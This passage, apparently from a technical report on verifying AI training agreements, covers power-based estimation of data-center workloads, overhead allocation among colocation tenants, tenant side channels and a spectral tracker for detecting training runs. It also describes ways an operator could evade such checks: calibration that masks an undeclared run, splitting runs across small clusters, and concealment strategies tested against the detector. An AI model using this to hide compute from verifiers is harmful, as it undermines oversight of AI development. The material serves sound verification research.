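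Vercellino and colleagues, who measured H100 chips every 0.1 seconds, provide some of the profiles. Each of their servers holds four chips and two ordinary processors, with a combined rating of 3.52 kilowatts. An idle server drew about 420 watts. They fine-tuned a language model (trained a finished model a little further on new material) on 2 to 16 servers, and trained an image generator on 1 to 16. In both cases, average power rose in proportion to the number of servers, so a verifier can scale up a profile from a small test.

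The image generator's power draw on 16 servers varied widely around its average, from about 12 to 48 kilowatts, partly because the run stopped at intervals to produce test images. An estimate based only on a job list entry of "training, 16 servers" could be wrong by a factor of four at a given moment and still be right over an hour.

When serving a language model, by contrast, a server drew more power as the request rate rose, leveling off near 2.8 kilowatts at about 25 requests a second. Below that rate, a verifier would need the operator's traffic figures to predict the power.

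The same team built a facility model, DIPLOEE, on these profiles. For a training site, it generates jobs whose sizes and start times resemble those in the records of an AI laboratory in Shanghai. Jobs wait in a queue until enough servers are free, then each adds its measured profile to the site's total. For a serving site, the model takes the daily and weekly pattern of requests from Microsoft's published records, divides the requests among replicas so that answers arrive within about 10 seconds, and assigns each replica the power for its request rate. Both simulations covered a year in one-minute steps.

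With every server occupied, the 10-megawatt training site peaked at 7.3 megawatts and the 1-megawatt serving site at 0.8, or about 2.6 kilowatts per training server and 2.8 per serving server. Training drew slightly less than serving here, but far more in the example at the start of this section. The training jobs in the model were small and had long lulls, so a frontier run would probably draw more. Even so, a verifier who assumes that the chips drawing more power are the ones in training could mistake serving for training.

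Vercellino and colleagues designed the model for planning power connections, and it provides little evidence about how well a residual test would work. They simulated training and serving at separate sites, left out cooling, and did not compare the results with a site's meter readings.

Li comes closer to a real mixed site. The Chinese company Alibaba has published a 185-day record of 155,410 AI chips in 17 clusters, with hourly figures for how busy the chips were and a label for each job: training, online inference, offline inference or development. Li wanted to know how much of this load could pause when the grid is short of power, and for that had to estimate the power first. The estimate for one chip is

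p = r × [0.2 + 0.8 × g(u)]

where r is the chip's rated power, the 0.2 is its idle draw as a fraction of that rating, and u is how busy it is. The curve g depends on the label. A 700-watt chip that is 50% busy comes out at 560 watts if the label says training and 420 if it says offline inference. Online inference gets a minimum of 43% of rated power, because a chip that is producing answers token by token draws a good deal even when its reported activity is low.

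Li estimated that the whole fleet drew an average of 55.8 megawatts, including cooling. To see how far off that could be, Li repeated the calculation 300 times with different plausible values for the chips' ratings, idle draw, cooling and other inputs. The 5th and 95th percentiles were 45.7 and 69.1 megawatts. These errors don't average out over a longer record, since a wrong rating for a chip is wrong in every hour. The training curve alone may be 15% to 45% too high compared with measured averages.

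The record has no power meter readings, so there is no residual to report. If a meter had shown 60 megawatts, the extra 4.2 megawatts would be about twice the draw of a 2,048-chip run and well within the uncertainty.

A verifier with access to the site could do better than an outsider with a public data set, because the verifier could look up or measure chip ratings and the cooling ratio. The verifier could also adjust the uncertain figures until the prediction matches the meter over some weeks, and then watch for deviations. But if undeclared training was already running in those weeks, the adjustment would hide it. For example, the estimated cooling ratio would come out slightly too high, and the residual would stay at zero from then on. After such a calibration, the test is good at detecting jobs that start or stop but would probably miss one that had been running throughout.

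Li's estimates also bear on *WattScope*'s encouraging result. With the slow trend removed, the fleet's fluctuations were about 1.76 times as large as they would have been if its clusters varied independently. Busy hours tended to coincide across clusters, and Li could trace only about a third of the excess to the calendar and changes in capacity. The background in a large AI fleet may therefore fluctuate more than that in a collection of unrelated jobs. Within a cluster, however, different types of work partly offset each other, as expected when they compete for a fixed pool of chips.

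### When the operator supplies the job list

Both methods depend on records written by the operator, which is the party under inspection. *WattScope* requires the number and type of jobs, and a reconstruction requires the full list of jobs.

In the earlier example, 20,000 of the 100,000 chips are training. If the operator's records are out of date and show 10,000 training, 82,000 serving and 8,000 idle, the power predicted from them is 60 megawatts, which matches the meter. The residual is zero even though the declaration omits half of the training. A matching total rules out many false lists, but many others remain, including some with very different amounts of training. The total can still limit how much computation could be hidden, because it rules some lists out even when it can't identify the correct one.

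A nonzero residual is also hard to interpret. If those 82,000 chips really were serving and each drew 25 watts more than its profile, an error of about 4%, the meter would read 2 megawatts above the prediction. An undeclared 2,048-chip run would have much the same effect. Hourly changes in the residual may help distinguish the two. A residual caused by an error in the serving profile should grow and shrink with the number of serving chips, whereas one caused by a separate run would start and end with that run.

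Even an honest operator's list can be incomplete and inconsistent. Alibaba's record identifies five types of chip only by code name, so Li allowed their rated power to be anywhere from 250 to 700 watts. The job-state field is "Unknown" for almost every active job. About 114,000 of 36.7 million job identifiers have conflicting labels for type or priority. None of this suggests bad faith (the company published the record for researchers), but a verifier would have to decide how many such problems to tolerate before treating an inconsistency as a warning sign.

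Profiles also go out of date. Li's estimate of the fleet's load grew by 39% between the first week and the last as Alibaba added capacity, and the mix of work shifted from month to month. Vercellino and colleagues caution that power characteristics may differ for chips, models and network hardware they did not measure. A verifier would have to measure again after each large change or trust the operator's new figures. The temporary access to code that Scher and Thiergart propose would allow these measurements.

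A verifier may also be able to test a declaration by having the operator change the load. Li suggests pausing some low-priority jobs and watching the site's meter to find out how much relief the grid would get, and the same experiment could check whether chips are labeled correctly. If the operator pauses 10,000 chips that it has declared as training, and they go idle, the example site's load should drop by 9 megawatts. If the chips were serving instead, it should drop by 5. The calculation has to include the power that idle chips draw. Li puts the power of Alibaba's low-priority jobs at 6.0 megawatts but expects stopping them to reduce the load by only 3.6, because the idle chips would keep drawing the rest.

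Such a test reduces uncertainty only about the chips that the operator pauses. Pausing all the declared work would be far more informative, because the load should fall to the idle level of 10 megawatts and anything above that would need explaining, but it would also cut off every customer. Smaller pauses also disrupt work. If a training run that saves its progress once an hour stops without warning, it loses an average of half an hour of work on all the chips it was using.

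## How are power and cooling divided among tenants who share them?

The methods for splitting a total require an operator who can list every job on the site. A colocation data center has no such operator, because the landlord supplies space, power and cooling, and each tenant installs and runs its own machines. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) distinguishes colocation from "co-hosting", in which customers use machines that the data center provides, as they do at a cloud company. Islam, Ren and Wierman (2017), in *Exploiting a Thermal Side Channel for Power Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers*, put the number of colocation data centers in the United States at nearly 2,000.

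Each colocation tenant controls its own chips and schedules, so it counts as a separate operator for verification. A site with 20 tenants needs 20 declarations, and the landlord can confirm little beyond each tenant's power draw.

### Who holds the readings

A landlord that bills for actual use can measure a tenant's power at the branch circuit, the wiring protected by one breaker or one three-phase set of breakers. Equinix, a large colocation company, says branch circuit monitoring typically covers current, voltage, power and energy use. Customers can use Equinix's *Power APIs* to retrieve readings for a site, a cage (a fenced-off area), a cabinet or a single circuit, at intervals from five minutes to a day. According to *About Smart View*, Equinix keeps the data for up to 12 months and offers the service only to its colocation customers. A verifier would therefore need the tenant's consent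 or a legal right to the landlord's records.

These records can be quite accurate. Mission Critical Magazine's *RagingWire Uses TrendPoint Systems Power Meter at Sacramento Data Center* describes a site where 74 meters measured 16,000 circuits to within 1%. For a tenant drawing 6 megawatts, 1% is 60 kilowatts, or about what eight training servers draw. But five-minute readings are much too slow to show the one-second training cycle. A verifier also has to add up the right circuits, since servers often have two power cords on separate circuits. The daily report described in Equinix's *Power Consumption Report Column Definitions* marks each circuit as primary or redundant and includes both in the cage's total.

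Some tenants instead pay a flat rate, which Telehouse's *Metered Power Solutions* calls unmetered power. The landlord then has no billing reason to record what a circuit draws. Contracted capacity is a poor substitute for that record. Landlords typically sell about 120% of the power they can supply, because tenants rarely peak together, and they commonly limit a tenant's normal use to 80% of what it has paid for.

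Metered power strips and the servers' own sensors can give finer readings inside the rack, but the landlord has no access to them. EUDCA, the European data center association, cites the "strict separation" between landlords and their clients' servers as a reason landlords can't report incidents in that equipment. A landlord may know that a rack draws 40 kilowatts all night without knowing whether it is training a model or serving one, or whether the tenant has rented it to somebody else. A cloud provider owns the machines and can also log the traffic between them.

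### Why nobody can measure a tenant's overhead

Cooling and electrical losses (the overhead) can be 30% or even 50% of all the energy used in an average colocation site, according to *A New Perspective on Energy Accounting in Multi-Tenant Data Centers* (Islam and Ren, 2016). A meter can measure the total overhead of a shared chiller or battery system, but not each tenant's share of it.

Better instruments would not help, because part of the overhead has no single cause. Islam and Ren give a measured curve for the losses in one backup power system. If x is the load as a fraction of the system's rating, the loss, as a fraction of the same rating, is

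0.03455x² + 0.00959x + 0.03234

At 40% load the loss is about 4.2% of the rating. More than three quarters of that is the constant term, which is the power the system uses just to stay on and would not change if one of several tenants left. The squared term is also hard to divide, because it is larger than the sum of the tenants' separate squares. When loads of 6 and 4 share a system, (6 + 4)² is 100, but 6² + 4² is only 52. The other 48 arises because both tenants use the system at once.

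Fixed losses matter because backup equipment often runs at low load. A site that duplicates every unit for safety never loads any of them above 50% in normal operation, so these losses remain a large part of the total overhead.

Shared cooling has the same problem. *Real-Time Cooling Power Attribution for Co-Located Data Center Rooms with Distinct Temperatures* (Wang, Le and colleagues) describes the power of a shared cooling system as "analytically indivisible" among the rooms it serves. The total depends on the rooms' combined computing load and cannot be written as a sum of terms that each depend on one room.

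### Proportional, marginal and Shapley rules

Suppose two tenants draw 6 and 4 megawatts for computing, and the site's overhead in megawatts is

F(P) = 0.5 + 0.01 × P²

where P is their combined computing power. At 10 megawatts the overhead is 1.5, so the site feed reads 11.5. With no tenants the plant is off and the overhead is zero. The landlord can divide the 1.5 megawatts in several ways:

| Rule | 6 MW tenant | 4 MW tenant | Sum |
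|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Proportional | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| Marginal, whole tenant | 0.84 | 0.64 | 1.48 |
| Marginal, next megawatt | 1.20 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| Shapley | 0.85 | 0.65 | 1.50 |

The proportional rule gives each tenant the same share of the overhead as of the computing power, here 60% and 40%. It needs only the total overhead and each tenant's meter reading, which helps explain why landlords use it widely. *Carbon accounting in the Cloud* (2024) describes how Google allocates overhead in proportion to its machines' power. *An Allocation Model for Attributing Emissions in Multi-tenant Cloud Data Centers* (2023) also adopts a proportional formula for cooling, after noting that direct attribution would require measuring the temperature of every device a tenant uses. Some landlords instead divide the overhead according to the capacity each tenant has subscribed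 to, so a tenant with idle machines still gets a full share.

A marginal rule assigns each tenant the overhead it adds. If the 6-megawatt tenant left, the overhead would fall from 1.5 megawatts to 0.66, a saving of 0.84. If the 4-megawatt tenant left instead, it would fall to 0.86, a saving of 0.64. These shares total 1.48 megawatts, leaving 0.02 unassigned. The gap is small only by coincidence, because the rule assigns the fixed 0.5 to neither tenant but counts twice the 0.48 that arises from their sharing the site. Economists more often base marginal charges on the cost of a small increase. At a load of 10 megawatts, overhead rises by 0.2 megawatts per additional megawatt, and applying that rate to both tenants' full loads assigns 2.0 megawatts, a third more than the actual overhead.

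Marginal charges are useful for predicting what would happen if a tenant grew or left, but they can't account for where the site's power went, because they don't add up to the site's total.

The Shapley rule, from cooperative game theory, avoids this problem by treating the tenants as if they arrived one at a time. Each tenant's share is the overhead it adds on arrival, averaged over every possible order. The 6-megawatt tenant adds 0.86 if it arrives first and 0.84 if second, so its share is 0.85. The 4-megawatt tenant adds 0.66 or 0.64, so its share is 0.65. The added amounts sum to 1.5 in either order, so the shares do too.

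For n tenants the charge to tenant i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |X|! × (n − |X| − 1)! / n! ] × [ F(X and i) − F(X) ]

The sum runs over every group X of the other tenants, |X| is the number of tenants in the group, and F(X) is the overhead with only that group present. The fraction is the chance that exactly this group has arrived before tenant i. Every added tenant doubles the number of groups, and Islam and Ren report that an exact calculation for only 18 tenants took more than 20 minutes. They found a shortcut for overhead of the form aP² + bP + c:

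φᵢ = pᵢ × (aP + b) + c / n

Here pᵢ is the tenant's own computing power. The tenants split the fixed part equally and the rest in proportion to use. For the 6-megawatt tenant this gives 6 × 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.85, as before. Wang and colleagues sped up the calculation for cooling in two ways. Their neural network approximates the Shapley charges to within 2.4% on average, and their rule of thumb is faster but off by 6%.

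### Is the Shapley division the true one?

Islam and Ren call the Shapley rule fair because it is the only rule that meets four conditions. The charges must add up to the total, tenants with the same effect on overhead must pay the same, a tenant with no effect must pay nothing, and charges for separate units and periods must add together. In their example of a violation, three tenants share a backup power system for two days. Two of them would have caused the same losses, whether each was alone or sharing with the third tenant, but the landlords' usual rules assigned them different amounts.

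The conditions are reasonable, but adopting them is still a choice. A landlord could decide that larger tenants should pay more of the fixed cost without making a measurement error. *WattScope*, the project that split server readings among jobs, similarly describes dividing a server's idle power as "largely a subjective policy choice".

The Shapley rule also requires knowing the overhead when only some of the tenants are present, which nobody has measured. Islam and Ren estimate it from a curve fitted to readings of the whole system.

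The split also depends on what counts as one tenant. If the 6-megawatt tenant held two contracts of 3 megawatts each, the fixed part would be split three ways, and the same machines would carry 0.93 megawatts of overhead instead of 0.85. Islam and Ren treat each rack as a separate tenant in their model. If every rack drew the same power, adding up the charges by company would give 0.90 and 0.60 megawatts, the same as a proportional split.

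The two rules differ by only 50 kilowatts here, the draw of about six training servers, but the gap can be much larger. Han, Kakadia and colleagues (2024) found that, on a single server, a Shapley rule changed the carbon emissions attributed to a workload by up to 43% compared with an energy-based rule. The same dispute arises over individual requests to an AI model. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026) describes a company, Neuralwatt, that bills each request for a share of the server's energy based on its token count, and cites earlier work showing that token-based rules violate the Shapley conditions.

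Heat that leaks between rooms also makes it harder to divide cooling power among tenants. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a server room 12°C warmer than its surroundings lost heat equal to 9% of its computing load through its walls, floor and ceiling. If the neighboring room belongs to another tenant, that tenant's air handlers have to remove the heat, and that tenant's meter records the extra power. Four rooms have six possible flows between pairs but only four heat balances, so one set of readings can't determine the flows. Wang and colleagues solved this by combining readings from times when the rooms were at different temperatures, since the flow between two rooms is proportional to their temperature difference.

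A verifier can avoid most of these disputes by leaving overhead out. The larger tenant in the example uses 60% of the site's computing power under every rule. The rule matters when an agreement counts a tenant's total energy, or when the only available figure is a bill that includes overhead. In those cases the agreement should name the rule, because a tenant could otherwise change its reported energy by switching rules.

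### What tenants can learn about each other

Tenants in the same hall can learn something about how much power their neighbors are using from the air and wiring they share and from the sound of the fans. Most of the research treats this as a security problem.

Hot air from one tenant's servers can drift to another's air inlets. The 2017 study by Islam and colleagues simulated a 200-kilowatt facility in which one tenant had six temperature sensors on its own racks. The researchers used these sensors and a rough airflow model to estimate the combined power of 840 neighboring servers, with an average error of about 3%. The error was low partly because much of the neighbors' load was constant. After a sudden simulated jump in load, the estimate took up to 15 minutes to catch up.

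Fan noise responds more quickly, since servers generally speed up their fans when they draw more power. Islam, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Some Like It Loud*, tested microphones in a working data center and in simulations. They detected 54% of the targeted periods of high combined load, and 48% of their alarms were correct. Each microphone had a range of only a few meters. They also note that the thermal method works poorly or not at all at sites that enclose their hot air, as modern ones increasingly do.

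Electrical noise can reveal how much power individual servers draw. A server's power supply leaves a faint high-frequency ripple in the building's voltage, and the ripple's frequency shifts with the server's power draw. In *Towards Server-Level Power Monitoring in Data Centers Using Single-Point Voltage Measurement*, Gupta, Talukder and colleagues wanted to use this to give landlords readings they can't otherwise get. With one sensor, they estimated the power of each of two servers over 18 hours with an error of about 3%. In a full hall, many ripples may overlap, and Gupta and colleagues describe scaling up as unsolved.

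These experiments all estimated power, and none tried to tell training from serving. A neighbor who wanted to do that would still face the difficulties described in the previous section. But even rough power figures can be revealing to somebody who knows a tenant's business. *Online Allocation with Differential Privacy* (2026) considers tenants who exchange energy figures so they can share a battery during peak hours. Each tenant adds random noise to its figures before sharing them, because a neighbor could combine them with other knowledge to infer what the tenant is doing.

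### Confidentiality for tenants who are not under inspection

A verifier's meter on a shared feed includes the load of every tenant behind it, even those with no connection to AI. Reporting only the total may not keep each tenant's load private. In the two-tenant example, a verifier who knows the other figures can subtract the inspected tenant's 6 megawatts and the overhead of 1.5 from the total of 11.5 to find that the neighbor draws 4. Only the uncertainty in the overhead hides the neighbor's exact load. With 20 tenants, the same subtraction reveals only the combined load of the other 19.

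European data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment report to an EU database every year. The rules call for measuring the computing equipment's combined energy use at the site's backup power systems, without a breakdown by tenant. Landlords can collect further figures from tenants through an anonymous internal mechanism. The European Commission and national governments can see each site's figures but publish only national and EU totals. Even so, DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a trade association, questioned whether tenants' confidential data would be secure and asked for a delay until 2026. A verifier could learn almost nothing about a two-month training run from an annual total for a whole site.

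Proposals for verifying AI agreements go further in protecting data because they need more detailed readings. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to workloads that use thousands of AI chips for several months, have the parties vet and constrain the sensors, and analyze the readings confidentially. This limit would exempt a bank's ordinary servers from inspection, but a reading from a shared feed would still include their power. To exclude it, the verifier has to meter the AI tenant's own circuits.

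Metering only the inspected tenant's circuits gives a more accurate reading for that tenant, since it excludes the neighbors' power use, but the verifier can no longer see whether undeclared training is running on other tenants' circuits. Inspectors could check that the other racks contain no AI chips, and the landlord could supply one combined reading for them. If those racks drew 4 megawatts and the meters were off by 1%, 40 kilowatts would remain uncertain, enough for about five training servers. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could spread a large run over several smaller groups of chips, perhaps 5,000 each, so a verifier may have to watch relatively small data centers too. Its meters would then cover more uninvolved tenants.

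Averaging readings over longer intervals protects other tenants by removing detail, but it also removes the training cycle that a verifier might look for. The protection is limited, because *WattScope* could split five-minute readings among known jobs.

Adding noise involves the same tradeoff. Suppose a landlord wants to hide whether a neighbor ran a 1-megawatt job and adds noise of about 2 megawatts to each reading. If the noise is new each time, enough readings will still reveal the job, so the landlord has to limit how many it releases. But by the formula from Dong and colleagues, a verifier with a single noisy reading would be right only 69% of the time about whether a 2-megawatt run was present.

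Confidential analysis avoids this loss in principle. A sealed device could process the full readings and release only an answer, such as whether the inspected tenant's power matches its declaration. Scher and Thiergart discuss related hardware that could check a chip's work without revealing its contents. But both sides would have to trust the device, and Baker and colleagues list suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and models of a workload's expected power among the problems still to solve. If the device reported a mismatch, the verifier would also need an agreed way to find the cause, and the best evidence might be the detailed readings the neighbors wanted to keep private.

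## Can a large training run be picked out of a mixed site's power?

A verifier can't tell from a site's average power how much of it goes to training, so they have to look for a pattern over time, such as the roughly one-second cycle of a large synchronous run. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, by Tom Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham, tests whether a verifier could find that cycle with one meter on the whole site. In simulations, their method caught at least 96% of large runs from five minutes of readings and wrongly flagged 1% of recordings where serving was the main load. They have not yet tried it on a real site's meter.

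### A model of the training cycle

Companies rarely release power recordings from large AI sites, so the team generated its own with a model from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025). Ko and Zhu, both electrical engineers, built the model because they needed a realistic training load to study whether training could cause oscillations in a regional power grid.

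In their model, each iteration of training has a compute phase at full power and then a communication phase at about 30% less. The number of iterations per second is the run's iteration cadence, f₀, which lies between 0.5 and 1.5 hertz depending on the run. Iteration i lasts

Tᵢ = 1 / [f₀ × (1 + ξᵢ)]

where ξᵢ is a random number with a typical size of 0.1. At a cadence of 1 hertz, most iterations therefore take between 0.9 and 1.1 seconds. The compute phase fills 55% to 80% of each one, and both power levels vary by about 5% from one iteration to the next.

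Ko and Zhu took these figures from published measurements of chips and servers and from reports of grid oscillations near 1 hertz. The 30% drop is a mid-range value. Jensen and colleagues report drops of about 80% for an H100, while programs that overlap the two phases have shallower ones. The two-phase shape is better supported. *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) shows a power trace from a large training job on racks of H100 servers, and it alternates between high and low power in the same way.

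Breaking a power recording down by frequency gives its spectrum. A regular cycle produces a narrow peak in the spectrum, called a spectral line, at the cadence. It also produces weaker lines at two, three and more times that frequency, because the power jumps between levels instead of following a smooth wave. The verifier must decide whether a site's spectrum contains lines like these.

### Why serving leaves no line

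Serving also proceeds in steps. In each step, a replica produces one token for each request in its current batch. However, new requests join the batch and finished ones leave it at every step, so the work has no fixed rhythm. Replicas also don't synchronize their steps with one another.

Ko and Zhu left serving out of their model, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham modeled it themselves. Their serving model starts with a constant load at half of peak power. Decoding adds random fluctuations at all frequencies from 0.1 to 4 hertz, which grow and shrink over about five seconds because the AI model's specialized sub-networks get uneven amounts of work. Prefilling adds short pulses at random moments. The combined signal has plenty of power near 1 hertz, but it is spread out, so no single frequency stays stronger than those around it for long.

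The team deliberately made serving noisy by treating the whole serving load as a single replica, while real sites have many. If M replicas fluctuate independently, their combined power grows in proportion to M, but the fluctuations grow only as √M. With 100 replicas, the fluctuations would be a tenth as large relative to total power as with one. Real replicas aren't fully independent, because user demand rises and falls for all of them together, but those changes take hours and hardly affect the spectrum near 1 hertz.

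Still, serving is the weaker half of the simulation, because nobody has compared it with measured serving power. *From Servers to Sites* (2026), whose model is based on measured traces, describes chips that shift rapidly among prefilling, decoding and idling as traffic changes. That broadly fits the simulation, but it doesn't confirm the sizes and frequencies the team chose for it.

### Why the line wanders

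Random variation in iteration length blurs the training line without moving its center. A line at 1 hertz becomes about 0.06 hertz wide. Slower changes do move the center. No iteration can finish until the slowest chip does, so one overheating chip, busy processor or congested network link slows the whole run. The production studies that the team cites found that such faults cut throughput by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes over a day shift throughput by another 1% or 2%.

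To represent this, Kimpson, Baker and Graham set the cadence in iteration i to f₀ × gᵢ, where

gᵢ − 1 = 0.98 × (gᵢ₋₁ − 1) + εᵢ

The factor g starts at 1. At each iteration it moves 2% of the way back to 1 and gets a small random push, ε. A slowdown therefore lasts for about 50 iterations, or a little under a minute at 1 hertz, before the cadence drifts back. The team varied the size of the pushes so that the cadence typically strayed from its base value by between 0 and 1.5 hertz. The upper end is far larger than the shift an ordinary fault would cause. A fault that cuts throughput by 30% would move a 1-hertz run by only 0.3 hertz.

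### Following the line

The detector looks for a peak that persists and moves slowly. Engineers developed this method for passive sonar, and physicists later used it to search for gravitational waves.

The computer first cuts the five-minute recording into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the next by half, and calculates a spectrum for each frame. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 1/16 of a hertz apart, so the searched band, 0.3 to 1.7 hertz, contains 23 frequency bins. Longer frames would give finer bins, but the line would have more time to move within each frame.

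Next the computer compares each bin with the median of all the bins in its frame:

L = ln(power in the bin / median power in the frame)

A bin at the median scores 0, and a bin with ten times the median power scores 2.3. If the whole site gets busier, all the bins rise together and the scores don't change.

The last step picks one bin in each frame to form a path through the recording. The path's score is

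V = (1/36) × (sum of L along the path − number of bins moved between frames)

and the detector reports the highest score that any path achieves. Each move to a neighboring bin costs one point, which is as much as the path would lose in one frame by following a signal 2.7 times weaker. A path can afford a few moves to stay on a strong line. Random peaks appear in a different place in every frame, so a path that chases them loses points about as fast as it gains them.

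There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, far too many to score one by one. The Viterbi algorithm keeps only the best path ending at each bin in a frame. Any longer path through that bin should begin with this best path, so the algorithm can discard the others. Extending the surviving paths to the next frame takes 23 × 23 comparisons, and the whole recording takes fewer than 19,000.

Because the detector picks the best path it can find, even pure noise gets a positive score. One simulated recording of serving scored 0.73. The team therefore scored recordings without a large training run and set the threshold at the value that only 1% of them exceeded, about 0.91. The false-alarm rate is thus 1%, and the detection rate is the fraction of recordings with a large run that score above the threshold.

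To set the threshold at a real site, a verifier would need recordings from times when no large run was under way, or artificial ones derived from the site's own readings. An undeclared run already under way would make the threshold too high, just as it would spoil the calibration of a job list.

### How well the tracker did

One dominant load accounts for 90% of the simulated site's peak computing power. Four small training runs share another 5%, and four fine-tuning jobs share the last 5%. At each level of drift, Kimpson, Baker and Graham generated 200 five-minute recordings with a training run as the dominant load and 200 with serving as the dominant load, all with 20 meter readings a second.

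The small jobs produce weak lines in both sets, so the tracker had to distinguish a dominant run from small jobs, which is harder than telling a site with some training from a site with none. But a site where one job takes nine-tenths of the power is barely mixed, and a smaller run would be harder to find.

The tracker detected every run when the cadence strayed by 0.4 hertz or less. It detected 99% at 0.8 hertz and 96% at 1.5.

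For comparison, the team tried two tests that look for a line at a fixed frequency. One, a matched filter, averages the spectra of 51-second stretches and measures how far the tallest peak in the band rises above the median. It found 98% of runs without drift, because all the power of a steady line falls into the same bin. The bins are only 0.02 hertz wide, so a cadence that moves across 0.4 hertz spreads its power over about 20 of them and leaves no tall peak. The filter found 59% of runs with 0.1 hertz of drift and 23% with 0.4 hertz.

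The other test, the multitaper F-test, detects waves with a perfectly constant period throughout the recording. It never detected more than 3% of runs, because ordinary variation in iteration length varies the period even without drift.

The best possible performance was estimated with a statistical test that was given the average spectra of training and serving in advance. That test detected every run at every level of drift, so a better detector could gain at most four percentage points over the tracker. A real verifier wouldn't have those spectra. The tracker assumes only that there is one strong line that moves slowly, so its result is more relevant to an unfamiliar site.

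The percentages come from 200 recordings per case, so a 1% false-alarm rate allows only two of the 200 serving recordings to exceed the threshold. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the gap between 100% and 23% is far too large to be due to chance.

### The slowest meter that works

The tracker kept a detection rate of roughly 90% or better as long as the meter took at least two readings a second and each reading averaged the power over no more than half a second.

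The limit on averaging is easy to see with a run at exactly 1 hertz. A one-second average always contains one full iteration, wherever it starts, so every reading is the same and the cycle disappears. More generally, averaging over τ seconds multiplies a swing of frequency f by

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

With half-second averaging, a 1-hertz swing keeps 64% of its size, and the tracker still found 94% of runs across the whole range of cadences. With one-second averaging, it found 32% of runs, even at 20 readings a second.

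Half of the model's cadences are above 1 hertz, too fast for two readings a second to measure directly, but they reappear at lower frequencies, as the oscillation at the Texas cryptocurrency mine did. A 1.3-hertz cycle, for example, shows up at 0.7 hertz, where the tracker finds it just as easily. But at one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

This trick requires a meter without an anti-alias filter, the component that removes frequencies too fast for the reading rate. A meter with a sharp filter needs about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole band. The extra speed may be worth having, because an unfiltered meter also picks up faster oscillations unrelated to training. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) describes a two-hour oscillation of about 14.7 hertz caused by a data center's backup power units. A meter taking two momentary readings a second would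 have shown it at 0.7 hertz, in the middle of the searched band. Averaging each reading over half a second would have reduced it to about 4% of its size.

The meter's accuracy hardly matters by comparison. The simulated meter has random errors of about 0.5% of the average reading, and near 1 hertz these have thousands of times less spectral power than the fluctuations from serving. The phasor measurement units that grid operators already use are easily fast enough.

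Many meters inside data centers are too slow, though. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta site with about 83,000 chips. Its rack power supplies average their readings over one second and log them every few seconds, so they meet neither requirement. A verifier there would have to install another meter or change what the existing ones record.

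Detection also depends on the power cycle reaching the meter through the wiring between it and the chips. When the team simulated equipment that blocked at least 90% of the swing near 1 hertz, detection fell to roughly half, but blocking 50% made almost no difference. If power smoothing removed the swing entirely, the meter would again need to be on the chips' side of the smoothing equipment.

### Watching for a whole day

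With a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute window, a site with no large run would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 windows. A verifier can't send inspectors every time, so it has to combine the results from many windows into one decision.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham do this by turning each window's score into a piece of evidence. They first compare the score with those of 5,000 simulated windows without a large run. The p-value, p, is roughly the fraction of those windows that scored at least as high. Then they calculate

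e = 1 / (2√p)

and multiply the e-values of successive windows together. The alarm goes off when the product passes 1,000.

An ordinary window with a p-value of 0.5 gives an e-value of 0.7, which lowers the product. A p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 comparison windows gives about 35, so two such windows in a row are enough to raise an alarm after ten minutes.

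When there is no large run, e averages 1, and the product has no tendency to grow. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the product ever passes 1,000 to at most one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days without a large run, the test raised three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit.

The guarantee depends on the windows being independent. At a real site, a piece of equipment might produce the same misleading line for weeks, and the test would count it as new evidence in each window. The verifier would have to check the false-alarm rate on recordings made at that site over a long period.

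Combining windows is most useful against an operator who is hiding a run. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested several kinds of concealment by an operator who knows exactly how the detector works. Most made little difference to the tracker. The strongest hid the run in 73% of five-minute windows, but the combined test still detected 44% of such runs in the first hour, 75% by the sixth hour and 87% by the end of the day. Most of the remaining 13% would probably have escaped this test however long it continued.

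In small-scale training, this kind of concealment took 93% more computation to reach the same result, or 81% more after the team tuned the training settings to suit it. At 93%, a two-month run would take nearly four months on the same chips. However, the experiment used a model with 30 million parameters and a single data set, and frontier models are thousands of times larger. The extra computation for those could be higher or lower, and a determined operator may find a kind of concealment that the team didn't try.

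### Other loads with a regular beat

The tracker detects a regular cycle in the power, and training isn't the only thing that can cause one. To find out how often other loads would raise an alarm, the team simulated five:

- a job that performs every step of training but throws away each update to the model
- a job that calculates gradients and never applies them
- an unrelated program that repeats with training-like timing
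- a power controller that switches up and down at 0.4 hertz
- serving in which the load pulses 0.9 times a second

For this experiment, the team gave the verifier more than the tracker. Three decision rules combined several measures of each recording's rhythm and shape, and each load ran alone, without the small background jobs. The rules separated ordinary training from ordinary serving perfectly, but they also flagged each of the five other loads as training in at least 97% of recordings.

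Improving the detector cannot fix this entirely, because the job that throws away its updates has exactly the same simulated power as real training. When two loads produce the same signal, even the ideal algorithm in Dong and colleagues' calculation can only guess which is which. Few operators would have a reason to run a job that discards its updates, but some of the other cases could easily arise at an honest operator's site.

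The power controller is based on a real one. On a single Nvidia A100 chip, Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured a 0.31 to 0.45 hertz cycle that the chip's own power management produced whenever its load varied. This cycle should matter less at a large site, because the controllers on different chips aren't synchronized. Across 10,000 chips, their combined swing should be only about 100 times one chip's swing, while the combined swing from a synchronous training run is 10,000 times one chip's.

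Some serving may be regular too. Machines that only do prefilling under constant heavy demand could fall into a steady rhythm, and so could offline inference. For example, a company running a long overnight evaluation of its model might trigger the alarm without training anything.

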